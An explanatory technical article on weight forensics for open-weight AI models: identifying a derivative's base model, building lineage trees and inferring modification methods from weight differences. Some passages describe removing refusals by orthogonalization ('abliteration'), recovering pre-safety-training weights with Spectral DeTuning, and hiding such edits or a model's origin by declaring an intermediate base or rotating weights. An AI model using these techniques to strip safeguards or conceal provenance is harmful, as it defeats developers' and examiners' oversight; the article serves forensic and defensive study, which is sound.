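# Inferring how a released model was modified from its weights alone

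## What released weights are and what is being asked of them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. People who change one usually put their version on a public site, most often Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Many of these are altered copies of a few well-known originals. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 such copies, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

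A derivative is a released model that someone made by altering the weights of another model, called the base model. Makers of derivatives often publish the new weights without explaining how they produced them. An outside examiner can try to infer the method by subtracting the base model's weights from the derivative's and working out what kind of procedure would produce that difference.

### What a weight file holds

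Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers with the same layout. Mistral-7B, a much-copied model with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers. Most releases use bf16, a 16-bit number format precise to two or three significant digits. At two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up roughly 15 GB.

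In the common safetensors format, each file opens with a header that lists every block of numbers by name, shape, number format and position, as *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains. A typical name is "model.layers.12.mlp.down_proj.weight", which identifies one matrix in one layer. Naming schemes differ between model families, so the paper's tool for tracing a model's ancestry first translates the names into common roles. The header takes up only kilobytes, and an examiner can read a model's whole layout before downloading any of its weights.

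The first large block is the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Mistral-7B, each row is 4,096 numbers long. When the model runs, a token's row becomes the starting value of a vector called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it.

A layer does this in two steps. In the attention step, query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens are relevant, a value matrix extracts information from them, and an output matrix adds that information to the stream. In the MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, one or two matrices widen the vector, a simple non-linear function acts on it, and a "down" matrix returns it to the stream's width. Normalization vectors, with one number per coordinate, rescale the stream before each step. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for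 every possible next token.

Only the embedding, the attention output matrices and the MLP down matrices write to the residual stream; the rest read from it. At least one of the methods below edits the matrices that write and can leave those that read unchanged.

### The weight difference, its rank and its singular values

Take one matrix W from the base model and the matrix W′ in the same place in the derivative. The weight difference is ΔW = W′ − W. Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

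```
  base W         derivative W′        ΔW = W′ − W
 2  1  0         2.3  1  0.4          0.3  0  0.4
 0  3  1         0.6  3  1.8          0.6  0  0.8
 1  0  2         1.6  0  2.8          0.6  0  0.8
```

Six of the nine entries have changed. W′ on its own shows no pattern, but every row of the difference W′ − W is a multiple of (3, 0, 4). The whole difference is therefore the product of a column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), a row (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a size, 1.5. For any input, the change adds 1.5 times the input's component along (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the output, in the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). W′ and W treat the rest of the input identically.

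Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds such a description for any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of pieces of this kind, largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a left vector (the column), each v a right vector (the row), and each σ a singular value (the size). All the vectors have length one, the left vectors are perpendicular to each other, and so are the right vectors. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. In the example, W and W′ both have rank three, the most a three-by-three matrix can have, while ΔW has rank one, so the low rank of the change is visible only after the subtraction.

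Rank is also sensitive to small changes. Adding 0.1 to the middle entry of ΔW makes its rank two. In real files, rounding slightly changes nearly every entry, so a strict count of non-zero singular values would almost always be at or near the maximum. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use the usual remedy of counting only the singular values above a small threshold.

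### Five ways of altering a model

Full fine-tuning trains the base model further on new examples, and every weight may change. Horwitz and colleagues treat the resulting differences between the base and fine-tuned weight matrices as full rank.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of training a model that updates far fewer numbers. It holds W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change: W′ = W + BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, ΔW has rank at most r. Mistral-7B's attention output matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers instead. The maker can publish B and A as a separate "adapter" file, which shows that LoRA was used, or add their product to W and release what looks like any other full model. An examiner has to infer the method from the weights only in the second case.

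Orthogonalization edits a model's weights without training. The maker picks a direction in the residual stream, given by a unit vector d, and replaces each matrix W that writes to the stream with W′ = W − ddᵀW, which can no longer write along d. When d is the direction linked to the model's refusals, practitioners call the edit abliteration.

A merge is a model computed from the weights of several others. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) stresses that merging needs neither the original training data nor heavy computation. The simplest merge averages the models' weights. Another common method subtracts the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's to get its task vector τ, then adds the task vectors to the base, scaled by a factor λ: base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …).

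Distillation trains a student model using a teacher model's outputs but not its weights. The student's weights change as they would in any other training, through full fine-tuning or a LoRA.

Makers also combine these methods, and the names they choose are a poor guide to what they did. In late October 2026, one of the trending models on Hugging Face was a derivative of Qwen3.8-27B with 1.73 million downloads. Its name contains about a dozen labels, including "Turbo", "Heretic" and "Uncensored". A reader can guess several of the modifications from that name, but not their order, their strength or which of them involved training.

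### Origin, method and effect

People often conflate three questions about a derivative: which model it came from (origin), how its maker changed that model (method), and what the change makes the model do (effect). Answering one may not help answer the others.

In one of Bin Adil and Aamir's test cases, their tool identified a model's parent correctly but not how the model had been modified. It matched Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned model, to its parent, Llama-2-7b, but classed it as a quantized copy, meaning the same weights stored in a coarser number format. The fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the similarity between the two models was 0.9998, above the tool's cut-off of 0.999 for a change of format alone, and the two releases did use different formats. The correct class, "fine-tune", would still not have distinguished LoRA from full fine-tuning, because it covers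 both.

A modification's method and effect can also vary independently. A maker can remove a model's refusals by orthogonalization or by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. The two methods may produce much the same behaviour, but they leave different weight differences. Conversely, a rank-16 LoRA trained on medical questions and one trained on malware both leave weight differences of rank 16 at most, so the rank doesn't reveal the subject matter.

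An examiner wants to determine the method used to modify a model. They must first identify the model's origin, because they need the base model's weights to subtract from the released weights. The modification's effect is mostly studied by people who run and test the model.

### What Hugging Face records about parentage

Looking up how a model was modified would be simpler than inferring it from the weights. Each model repository can carry a model card, a text file with structured fields at the top, including a base_model field for the parent. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the uploader enters one model identifier, or a list of them for a merge. The site then infers the relationship and labels it "adapter", "merge", "quantized" or "finetune", unless the uploader sets the label by hand.

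There is no label for orthogonalization or distillation, and none that separates full fine-tuning from a LoRA folded into the weights, so even a complete and honest entry would leave much about the method unknown. Uploaders also don't have to make an entry. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, they "can specify" a base model, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the field as optional and unverified.

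The usual estimate is that over 60% of models have no documented parentage. It comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who studied more than 800,000 models. About 290,000 had no model card. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to sort the remaining cards, and it classed about 35% of them as containing nothing useful about the parent. Together that makes some 470,000 models, which is closer to 59%, and part of that count depends on Llama 3's reading of the cards. Many of the other 330,000 cards, which were classed as informative, named only the original ancestor. From a hand check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the direct parent, or at most about a fifth of all the models in the study.

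The figure has also changed in later citations. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models lack a model card. That is inconsistent with Horwitz and colleagues, who found that 36% lacked one, and with *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which counted cards for 67% of models. The 60% makes sense as the share of models with missing parentage, not missing cards.

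Counting the base_model field directly gives nearly the same figure. librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, an undated page from when the site had about 887,000 models, found the field filled in for 37.95% of them, which leaves about 62% without it. That share somewhat overstates how much information is missing, since models trained from scratch have no parent to name.

All of these shares count every model equally, whether or not anyone uses it. But 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report. The models people actually run could be much better documented than average, or no better.

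When the field is empty, the card's text sometimes names the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derivatives with known base models, after the structured fields had been removed. Taking the first model identifier in the text gave the right base for about 54% of them. The rate is presumably lower for undocumented derivatives, since the tested ones all had a base on record somewhere. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) fills in missing entries automatically by combining any existing metadata tags with config.json, the settings file that comes with most models.

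Incomplete documentation is probably due more to neglect than to concealment. In the survey behind *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 65.7% of respondents who release models blamed time pressure for it, 40.0% blamed technical complexity, and only 10.5% said that details of the base model were proprietary, though a maker with something to hide has little reason to say so in a survey. The cause matters to an examiner because a careless maker leaves the weights as the modification method produced them, whereas someone hiding a model's origin may also disguise the files. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberately reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of the four kinds of comparison their tool makes.

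### What the examiner has to work with

A maker who releases a model for download has to include its weights but can leave the model card blank. For this reason, Horwitz and colleagues chose weights as their only evidence. The examiner has every matrix of the modified model, at whatever precision the maker released it, and usually a candidate for the base model. The examiner does not have the training data, the training code and its settings, any intermediate versions, or the maker's cooperation.

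The work can be done without a large laboratory. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a seven-billion-weight model with its candidate parents in about two minutes on a laptop, using a sample of 100 to 300 MB of the file. Tests for how a model was modified tend to need whole matrices, because rank is a property of the complete difference between two matrices, but they can process the matrices one at a time.

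The candidate base model is the weak point in this position, because a matching layout does not prove that it is the true base. OpenLLaMA has the same matrix shapes as Meta's Llama but was trained independently, and Horwitz and colleagues list three unrelated image models (DINO, MAE and CLIP) that share one architecture. Subtracting the wrong base gives a large, patternless ΔW that could be mistaken for heavy retraining. If the true base was never published, the examiner cannot compute ΔW at all.

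## Finding the base model a derivative came from

If a derivative's model card names a base, an examiner can check that claim against the weights, but if the card doesn't name one, they have to compare the derivative with every plausible candidate.

Both comparisons rely on the fact that two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights when compared one by one, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative stays recognizably close to its base.

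### One suspect and a list of candidates

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a suspect model with 37 foundation models from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. For each foundation model, it stores a weight fingerprint, which is about 1.5 MB of statistics and sampled values. The tool samples about half a million weights from each matrix, in 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. A fixed seed and the matrix's role and layer number determine the blocks' positions, regardless of the weights' values. Any two models with the same matrix shapes are therefore sampled at the same positions, so the tool can compare the samples weight by weight.

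The most direct of the four signals is the cosine between the two lists of sampled weights, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated, because then the positive and negative products cancel out. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model with the same shapes. This gap is wide enough that the cosine alone can identify the base model in most ordinary cases.

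Another signal is how the spread of the weights varies across layers. For each kind of matrix, the tool calculates the standard deviation in every layer, which gives a curve with one point per layer, and then correlates the suspect's curve with the candidate's. This signal survives much heavier retraining than the cosine does, but unrelated models also score well above zero on it. The usual reference values, 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derived ones, come from the anonymous analysis behind the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model.

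Ye, Tian and colleagues found in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) that the standard deviations of the different matrix types form a similar profile in all the models of a family, including Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Neither of those two is a fine-tune of the other, because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size. The resemblance probably comes from a shared architecture and training recipe, so matching standard deviations are better evidence that two models belong to the same family than that one was derived from the other.

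The tool also compares the normalization vectors, which are small enough to read in full and change little even in long training runs. The last signal is the singular value spectrum, the 32 largest singular values of matrices from every fourth layer. Reordering or rotating a matrix changes its entries but not its singular values, so a suspect that scores low on the other three signals and high on this one may be a disguised copy. modelDNA reports this combination as an anomaly. However, the singular values are only sure to stay the same for whole matrices. In its fast mode the tool estimates the spectrum from a band of 192 rows, and reordering the rows changes which ones fall in the band.

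### From four scores to a verdict

A logistic model combines the four scores into a probability that the suspect derives from the candidate. Bin Adil and Aamir allow only non-negative coefficients, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If a signal is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average score of unrelated pairs, which biases the result towards "unrelated". They chose this because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed derivative.

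At a probability of 0.90 or more, the tool reports a derivation and labels it an exact copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or, for heavier retraining, "same lineage". If candidates from two different families both reach 0.90, the label is "likely merge". Between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool abstains and returns "same family, unresolved". It also returns this label when two candidates from one family score within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. The other two labels are "no match" and "insufficient" evidence.

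To test the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir collected 15 models whose parentage the publishing organizations had documented themselves. They set aside two in which they expected the tool to abstain, and scored the other 13 against eight candidate bases. As negatives they used 107 pairs of models from different families. The results contained no errors:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| True parent ranked first | 13 of 13 |
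| Negatives scoring 0.90 or more | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest score for a true parent | 0.943 |
| Highest score for an unrelated model | 0.660 |

Bin Adil and Aamir describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on this data, but the highest-scoring unrelated pair falls inside it. That score was high enough for the tool to report a possible relationship, though not a definite one.

The sample is also small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, and the pairs are not independent, because the same few bases recur. The negatives also leave out wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral version 0.3 for a model made from version 0.1. Bin Adil and Aamir had a good reason for this, since such models share a lineage and a match between them isn't a false accusation. But an examiner who intends to subtract the base needs the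 exact version, and the benchmark's only evidence on identifying it is the 13 rankings.

In two of the 13 verdicts, the tool named the right origin but misidentified how the model had been modified. In one of them, it took Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, the light fine-tune, for a change of number format. The tool also makes the reverse mistake. When a base model is rounded to four bits or fewer, the rounding noise is as large as the effect of a light fine-tune, and the tool labels the copy "fine-tune", with a warning attached. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that separating the two cases requires a test on the difference between the models, because a threshold on their similarity can't do it.

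The other was AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from a merge. All its ancestors are fine-tunes of Mistral, so no second family could trigger the merge label, and the tool returned "same family, unresolved". Most merges combine fine-tunes of one base, so such a scan will miss most of them. modelDNA can separately estimate a merge's proportions, but the user has to supply the list of possible source models.

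The two models set aside show where the comparison stops working. SOLAR-10.7B is a 48-layer model built by stacking layers from a 32-layer one. Its layers no longer line up with the original's, so the tool reported no match. The other was a copy in GPTQ, a format that packs weights into four-bit integers. The tool couldn't unpack the weights and returned no verdict, although the signals it could still compute ranked the true parent first.

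### Reconstructing a family tree from weights

A list of foundation models is of little use if the suspect model's direct parent is itself a derivative. In that case, an examiner can download the whole family and work out which model descends from which. Horwitz and colleagues' method for this, MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery), takes a set of models with the same architecture and returns a tree with an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

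The method begins by measuring the distance between every pair of models. For fully fine-tuned models u and v with L layers, this is the average size of the difference between matching weight matrices:

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between two models. Unrelated models are much further apart, so a standard clustering algorithm can first sort a mixed collection into separate families.

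For LoRA models, the method measures distance as the rank of the difference between two models' weights, taking the highest rank found in any layer. Suppose two children of the same base have LoRAs of rank 16 and 32. Those are their distances from the base, but their distance from each other can be as high as 48. The base is therefore closer to each child than the children are to each other.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

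k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The list −1, 1, −1, 1 has a kurtosis of 1, the list 0, 0, 0, 4 has one of about 2.3, and a bell curve has one of 3. Horwitz and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of weight matrices during training and found that it rose almost steadily in pre-training and fell almost steadily in fine-tuning. They tentatively suggest that a large, varied dataset may push weights towards more extreme values, which a narrow task doesn't need. Of the four statistics they tried, only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction across all their models.

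In a family of fine-tuned models, then, the parent should have the higher kurtosis. MoTHer adds a penalty to any arrow that runs the other way, equal to 0.3 times the average distance. Take three models A, B and C, with kurtosis falling from A to C and distances of 1.0 between A and B, 1.1 between B and C, and 1.5 between A and C. The average distance is 1.2 and the penalty is 0.36:

```
arrow     distance   penalty   cost
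A → B       1.0        0       1.00
B → A       1.0        0.36    1.36
B → C       1.1        0       1.10
C → B       1.1        0.36    1.46
A → C       1.5        0       1.50
C → A       1.5        0.36    1.86
```

The final step is to find the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of arrows with the lowest total that gives every model except one exactly one parent and contains no loops. In the example it is A → B → C, with a total of 2.10. The next lowest has B as the parent of both A and C and totals 2.46. Without the penalty, these two trees and C → B → A would tie. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the minimum tree without trying them all. A penalty tolerates errors better than a ban because clear evidence from the distances can outweigh one misleading kurtosis value.

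### How well the tree method works

Horwitz and colleagues trained several hundred image classifiers to test MoTHer. Each main collection contained 105 models in five families, and a prediction counted as correct only if both the link and its direction were right. MoTHer recovered every link for LoRA models of varying rank. Accuracy was 96% when all the LoRAs had the same rank and 94% for fully fine-tuned models. In a collection that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning, accuracy was 90% within each family. The researchers report 83% for that collection as a whole but don't explain why this is lower than the figure for every family.

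Setting 90% of the weights to zero reduced the method's accuracy only from 89% to 85%, and quantizing half of the models reduced it by less than one percentage point. Accuracy was still 79% on a deeper tree, a family of 121 models spanning five generations.

In a test on models its developers hadn't trained, MoTHer recovered three of the four links between versions 1.1 to 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose model cards describe their descent in unusual detail. It wrongly identified version 1.4 as a child of 1.3, when the two are siblings.

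To get that result, however, Horwitz and colleagues had to specify that each version continued the general training of the last, so kurtosis should rise from parent to child. MoTHer always requires this kind of information. They consider the requirement reasonable because people generally know whether a model is general-purpose or a specialized fine-tune. But an outside examiner may not know, since one of the examiner's aims is to find out whether the maker continued pre-training or fine-tuned on a narrow task.

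The choice of distance raises a similar problem, because the best one depends on how the maker modified the parent, which the examiner can't test properly before finding the parent. The rank-based distance is better for LoRA. When Horwitz and colleagues used the ordinary distance instead on the LoRA models of varying rank, accuracy fell from 100% to 78%. But the rank-based distance doesn't help with full fine-tuning, where every difference has full rank. In practice, an examiner can compute both distances and check whether any pair of models has a low-rank difference.

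### Family trees on Hugging Face

Real collections of models are messier than ones trained for an experiment. In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) compared MoTHer with their own new method on three model families from Hugging Face. They checked both methods against the documented part of each family. The table gives the share of models matched to the right parent.

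| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common parent for every model | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Atlas method | 79% | 80% | 85% |

On the Llama family, MoTHer did worse than naming the most common parent every time. Quantized copies cause a large part of the error. A quantized copy has almost the same weights as its base, so it is almost exactly as close to the base's children as the base is, and a method that picks parents by distance will often choose the copy instead.

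The atlas method avoids this by never treating a quantized model as a parent, a rule based on how people use the site. Among some 400,000 documented relationships, 99.41% of quantized models had no children, presumably because people who want to train a model further start from the full-precision version. Without this rule, the method's accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

The method uses upload dates instead of kurtosis to decide which of two related models is the parent. In 99.73% of the documented pairs, the parent had appeared on the site before the child. Dates also help to distinguish two patterns that look alike in the weights. A "snake" is a series of checkpoints from a single training run, in which each model is the parent of the next. A "fan" is a set of siblings trained from one parent with slightly different settings, and the siblings can be closer to each other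 than to the parent. Models with similar weights also have similar dates in a snake, but often don't in a fan. The method therefore measures how well closeness in weights matches closeness in time among each model's nearest neighbours. If the match is good, it picks the closest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise, it picks the oldest of the neighbours.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowledge about the site and its users. Relying on that knowledge is reasonable for mapping a million models, since most uploaders aren't hiding anything. It is weaker evidence in a dispute over one model, because upload dates aren't part of the weights, and patterns among people who document their models may not hold for someone who conceals a model's origin. Even for models whose uploaders documented their origin, the method picks the wrong parent for about one language model in five. It also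 can't identify a merge unless the model card declares one, and it doesn't represent distillation.

A language model's direct parent is often another derivative rather than a foundation model. In the same survey, only 55% of language models are one step from the root of their family, compared with over 96% of vision models, and more than 5% of language models are at least five steps away.

### Using a model's outputs as well

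An examiner who has a model's weights can also run the model, and some recent methods infer descent partly or wholly from models' outputs. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use only the probabilities that models assign to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of the training answers, and the model's descendants partly retain the increase.

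One method compares each possible parent with each possible child on every task that occurs in the family. A true child should show a clear gain over its parent on exactly one task, the one its maker trained it on. A grandchild should show gains on two tasks. If the supposed parent is the descendant, the supposed child should show a loss on at least one task, and siblings should show both a gain and a loss. The score for a pair is the largest gain minus the larger of the second-largest gain and the largest loss. With no losses, gains of 0.8, 0.1 and 0 give a score of 0.7, which suggests a parent and child, while gains of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 give only 0.3. The method then finds the tree with the highest total score.

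Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees of seven or nine language models each. The method found the right parent for 74% of models when the test questions were the training examples, and for 56% when they were fresh examples from the same datasets. The second result is only slightly better than the 51% from a simpler method that links models whose next-word predictions agree. Random guessing would give about 17% in a seven-model tree. The method also needs a complete list of the training tasks, and the main results assume that the root of the tree is known.

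An outside examiner has the weights but not the training examples or, usually, the list of tasks. The most useful result for this examiner is one that Ogawa and colleagues mention only as a reference value. Building a tree from the distances between weights recovered every link in all of their trees, but not the directions. Once the root is known, the directions follow, because every link must point away from it. In families as small and complete as these, an examiner could have reconstructed the full tree with only the weights and the foundation model.

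Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use both weights and outputs to test whether one model is another's direct parent or a more distant ancestor. They construct a third model by adding the difference between the supposed parent's and child's weights to the weights the parent was trained from. They then run all three models on the same inputs and convert each model's responses into a vector. If the supposed parent is the direct parent, a small trained network that combines the child's vector with the constructed model's should produce a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the parent's.

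In a family of small image classifiers, true parents scored between 0.83 and 0.88 on average, grandparents around 0.55, great-grandparents around 0.42, and unrelated models 0.20 or less. For descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. It was also good at rejecting more distant relatives proposed as the parent.

Shang and colleagues try to prove that the test works, but their proof assumes the main point, that the difference between two unrelated models can never behave like the result of fine-tuning. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and the collections of language models in the experiments were small. The method also needs known parent–child pairs to train on, the parent's starting weights, and suitable test inputs, some of which only the parent's owner may have. This makes it better suited to an official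 body hearing a complaint than to an examiner working alone.

### Recovering a base model that is missing

Sometimes the base model isn't available for comparison. In the atlas survey, 1,612 of the 33,870 models at the root of a family had disappeared from Hugging Face. The most prominent was Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose removal broke 3,038 references. Copies of a popular model usually survive elsewhere. A company may also release only fine-tuned versions of a model and never the base.

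If several derivatives of the missing base were made with LoRA, an examiner can calculate the base's weights from theirs. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces a method for this called Spectral DeTuning. The paper presents it as an attack because it can undo a model's safety training even if the developer kept the original weights private.

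Each derivative has the form W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where W is the shared base and Mᵢ is a low-rank LoRA change. One derivative isn't enough to separate the two, since moving any low-rank piece from Mᵢ to W leaves the sum the same. Subtracting one derivative from another cancels the base and leaves M₁ − M₂. Suppose each change has rank one, with left vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The difference then gives the plane that contains u₁ and u₂, but not which directions within it belong to which model. Subtracting a third derivative from the first gives the plane that contains u₁ and u₃, and the two planes meet only along u₁. The same reasoning works for the right vectors and for higher ranks. In principle, three derivatives with sufficiently different changes determine the base.

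Spectral DeTuning finds the solution by successive approximation:

1. Take the average of all the derivatives as a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each derivative, and keep only the r largest pieces of the singular value decomposition as the estimate of that derivative's LoRA change.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its derivative, and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
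4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Starting with r = 1 and raising it gradually makes the process faster and more accurate. In practice the method needs more than three derivatives. The next table compares the method with averaging the derivatives. It lists errors as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, so −16 corresponds to a typical error of about 10⁻⁸.

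| Missing base | LoRA derivatives used | Error of the average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, from instruction-tuned models | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, from preference-tuned models | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion derivatives came from a public site, while Horwitz and colleagues trained the others themselves. Recovering Mistral may have required more derivatives because those in each set were so alike, with the same settings and overlapping samples of one dataset. The method cannot distinguish changes shared by all the derivatives from the base model's own weights. So if every available derivative descends from an instruction-tuned version of a model, the method will recover that version rather than the original.

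Higher ranks also make recovery harder. When Horwitz and colleagues doubled the rank from 16 to 32 for the image classifier without adding derivatives, the squared error rose from less than 10⁻¹³ to between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵. Rounding also limits accuracy. Storing a weight of 0.01 in bf16 can shift it by 0.00003, thousands of times the typical errors in the table, so rounded files should yield a much rougher copy of the base. The method doesn't work for full fine-tuning, where the change to the weights can take any form.

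The procedure requires the rank of each LoRA, which the examiner can also work out without the base. The difference between two derivatives has a rank of at most the sum of their LoRA ranks, and normally exactly that. If three derivatives differ pairwise by ranks of 40, 72 and 96, their own ranks must be 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations and got every rank right. The same calculation can reveal that a model came from a different base. A derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, placed among derivatives of 1.5, differed from each of them by a matrix of full rank.

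### What a wrong base does to later tests

Every test of how a maker modified a model starts from ΔW, so an error in the base carries over into all of them. A completely unrelated base is easy to notice, because the cosine will be near zero. A close relative is more dangerous. Suppose someone trains a rank-16 LoRA on the instruction-tuned version of a model but names only the original foundation model on the card, as many uploaders do. Subtracting the foundation model gives

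ΔW = (instruction-tuned − foundation) + BA

Suppose a maker applies a rank-16 LoRA to an instruction-tuned model, and an examiner subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the result. The difference contains both the original developer's instruction tuning and the LoRA. The change from instruction tuning probably has full rank, so it hides the LoRA, and the examiner will conclude that the maker used full fine-tuning. Subtracting the instruction-tuned version instead would leave a difference of rank 16.

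An analyst can subtract the weights of each close relative from those of the released model and look for the simplest difference. If one candidate leaves a low-rank difference in every matrix, the two models are almost certainly closely related, since such a result would hardly ever arise by chance. The candidate may still not be the parent, because a rank-32 difference could come from one rank-32 LoRA or from two rank-16 LoRAs trained on the same base, one in each model. A full-rank difference is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with full fine-tuning of the candidate and with almost any derivative of a different base.

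These checks are designed to catch mistakes, but a dishonest maker can get around them. Someone who has removed a model's refusals could publish the edited model under another name, fine-tune it lightly, and declare the edited version as the base of the final release. The declaration would be true, the cosine would be close to 1, and ΔW would contain only the light fine-tuning. An examiner who trusts the declared base would miss the edit. To find it, the examiner has to trace that base back to a copy that the original developer published, and subtract that copy's weights as well.

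## Subtracting the two models and allowing for rounding

An examiner who has the base model's files can subtract them from the released model's in a few lines of code. The harder parts are lining up the two sets of files and deciding how much of the difference is only rounding.

### Lining up the two models

Each named block of numbers in a weight file is a tensor. Most tensors are matrices, and the normalization vectors are tensors too. The subtraction has five steps:

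1. Match the tensors by name, after translating the names into common roles if the two files use different schemes.
2. Compare the shapes.
3. Undo any format conversion.
4. Convert both tensors to 32-bit numbers and subtract.
5. List every tensor in which at least one entry of the difference is not zero.

Matching tensors by their position in the file is risky. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many files list tensors alphabetically rather than in the base model's order. The embedding matrix is the tensor most likely to differ in shape, because makers add tokens to the vocabulary. The examiner can still compare the rows for tokens that both models share.

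Format conversions can also change the order of a model's weights. For Llama-type models, the usual converter to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this reordering before they could compare a GGUF copy with its original.

Every bf16 number is also a 32-bit number, so converting from bf16 to 32-bit loses nothing. But if the developer released the base in 32-bit format and the maker saved the derivative in bf16, almost every entry will differ even if the maker changed nothing. In that case the examiner should round the base to bf16 before drawing up the list.

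Checking which bits differ is a quick way to test the alignment. When Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned bf16 models with their bases, most of the differences were in the lowest bits, and the sign bit almost never flipped. Between unrelated models, the differences were spread almost evenly over the bits. Frequent sign flips in a tensor therefore suggest that it was matched to the wrong tensor or compared with the wrong base model.

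A base model's official repository can also contain weights unrelated to the released model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the main version of its official base and got a cosine of 0.00. A checkpoint on another branch of the same repository gave 0.995. Subtracting the unrelated version produced a ΔW with almost the same concentration of energy in its leading direction as the genuine ΔW, so a later test on ΔW might not have exposed the error.

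### What the list of changed tensors shows

An examiner can find the unchanged tensors without subtracting by comparing hashes (short digests of each tensor's contents). Identical tensors are common. In a sample of 1,742 repositories, Wang and colleagues could cut the data by 11.1% by removing repeated tensors, but only by 3.8% by removing repeated whole files.

The list can already suggest a method. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how far two reinforcement-learning runs had moved each kind of weight, relative to its original size:

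| Weights | LoRA, 32-billion-weight model | Full fine-tuning, 14-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.000146 | 0.001063 |
| Attention | 0.000168 | 0.001140 |
| Output matrix | 0 | 0.000456 |
| Embedding | 0 | 0.000263 |
| Normalization | 0 | 0.000005 |

The runs also differed in model size and number of steps, so the sevenfold gap in the first two rows may not be due to the method alone. The zeros are easier to interpret, because LoRA changes only the matrices the maker attaches an adapter to.

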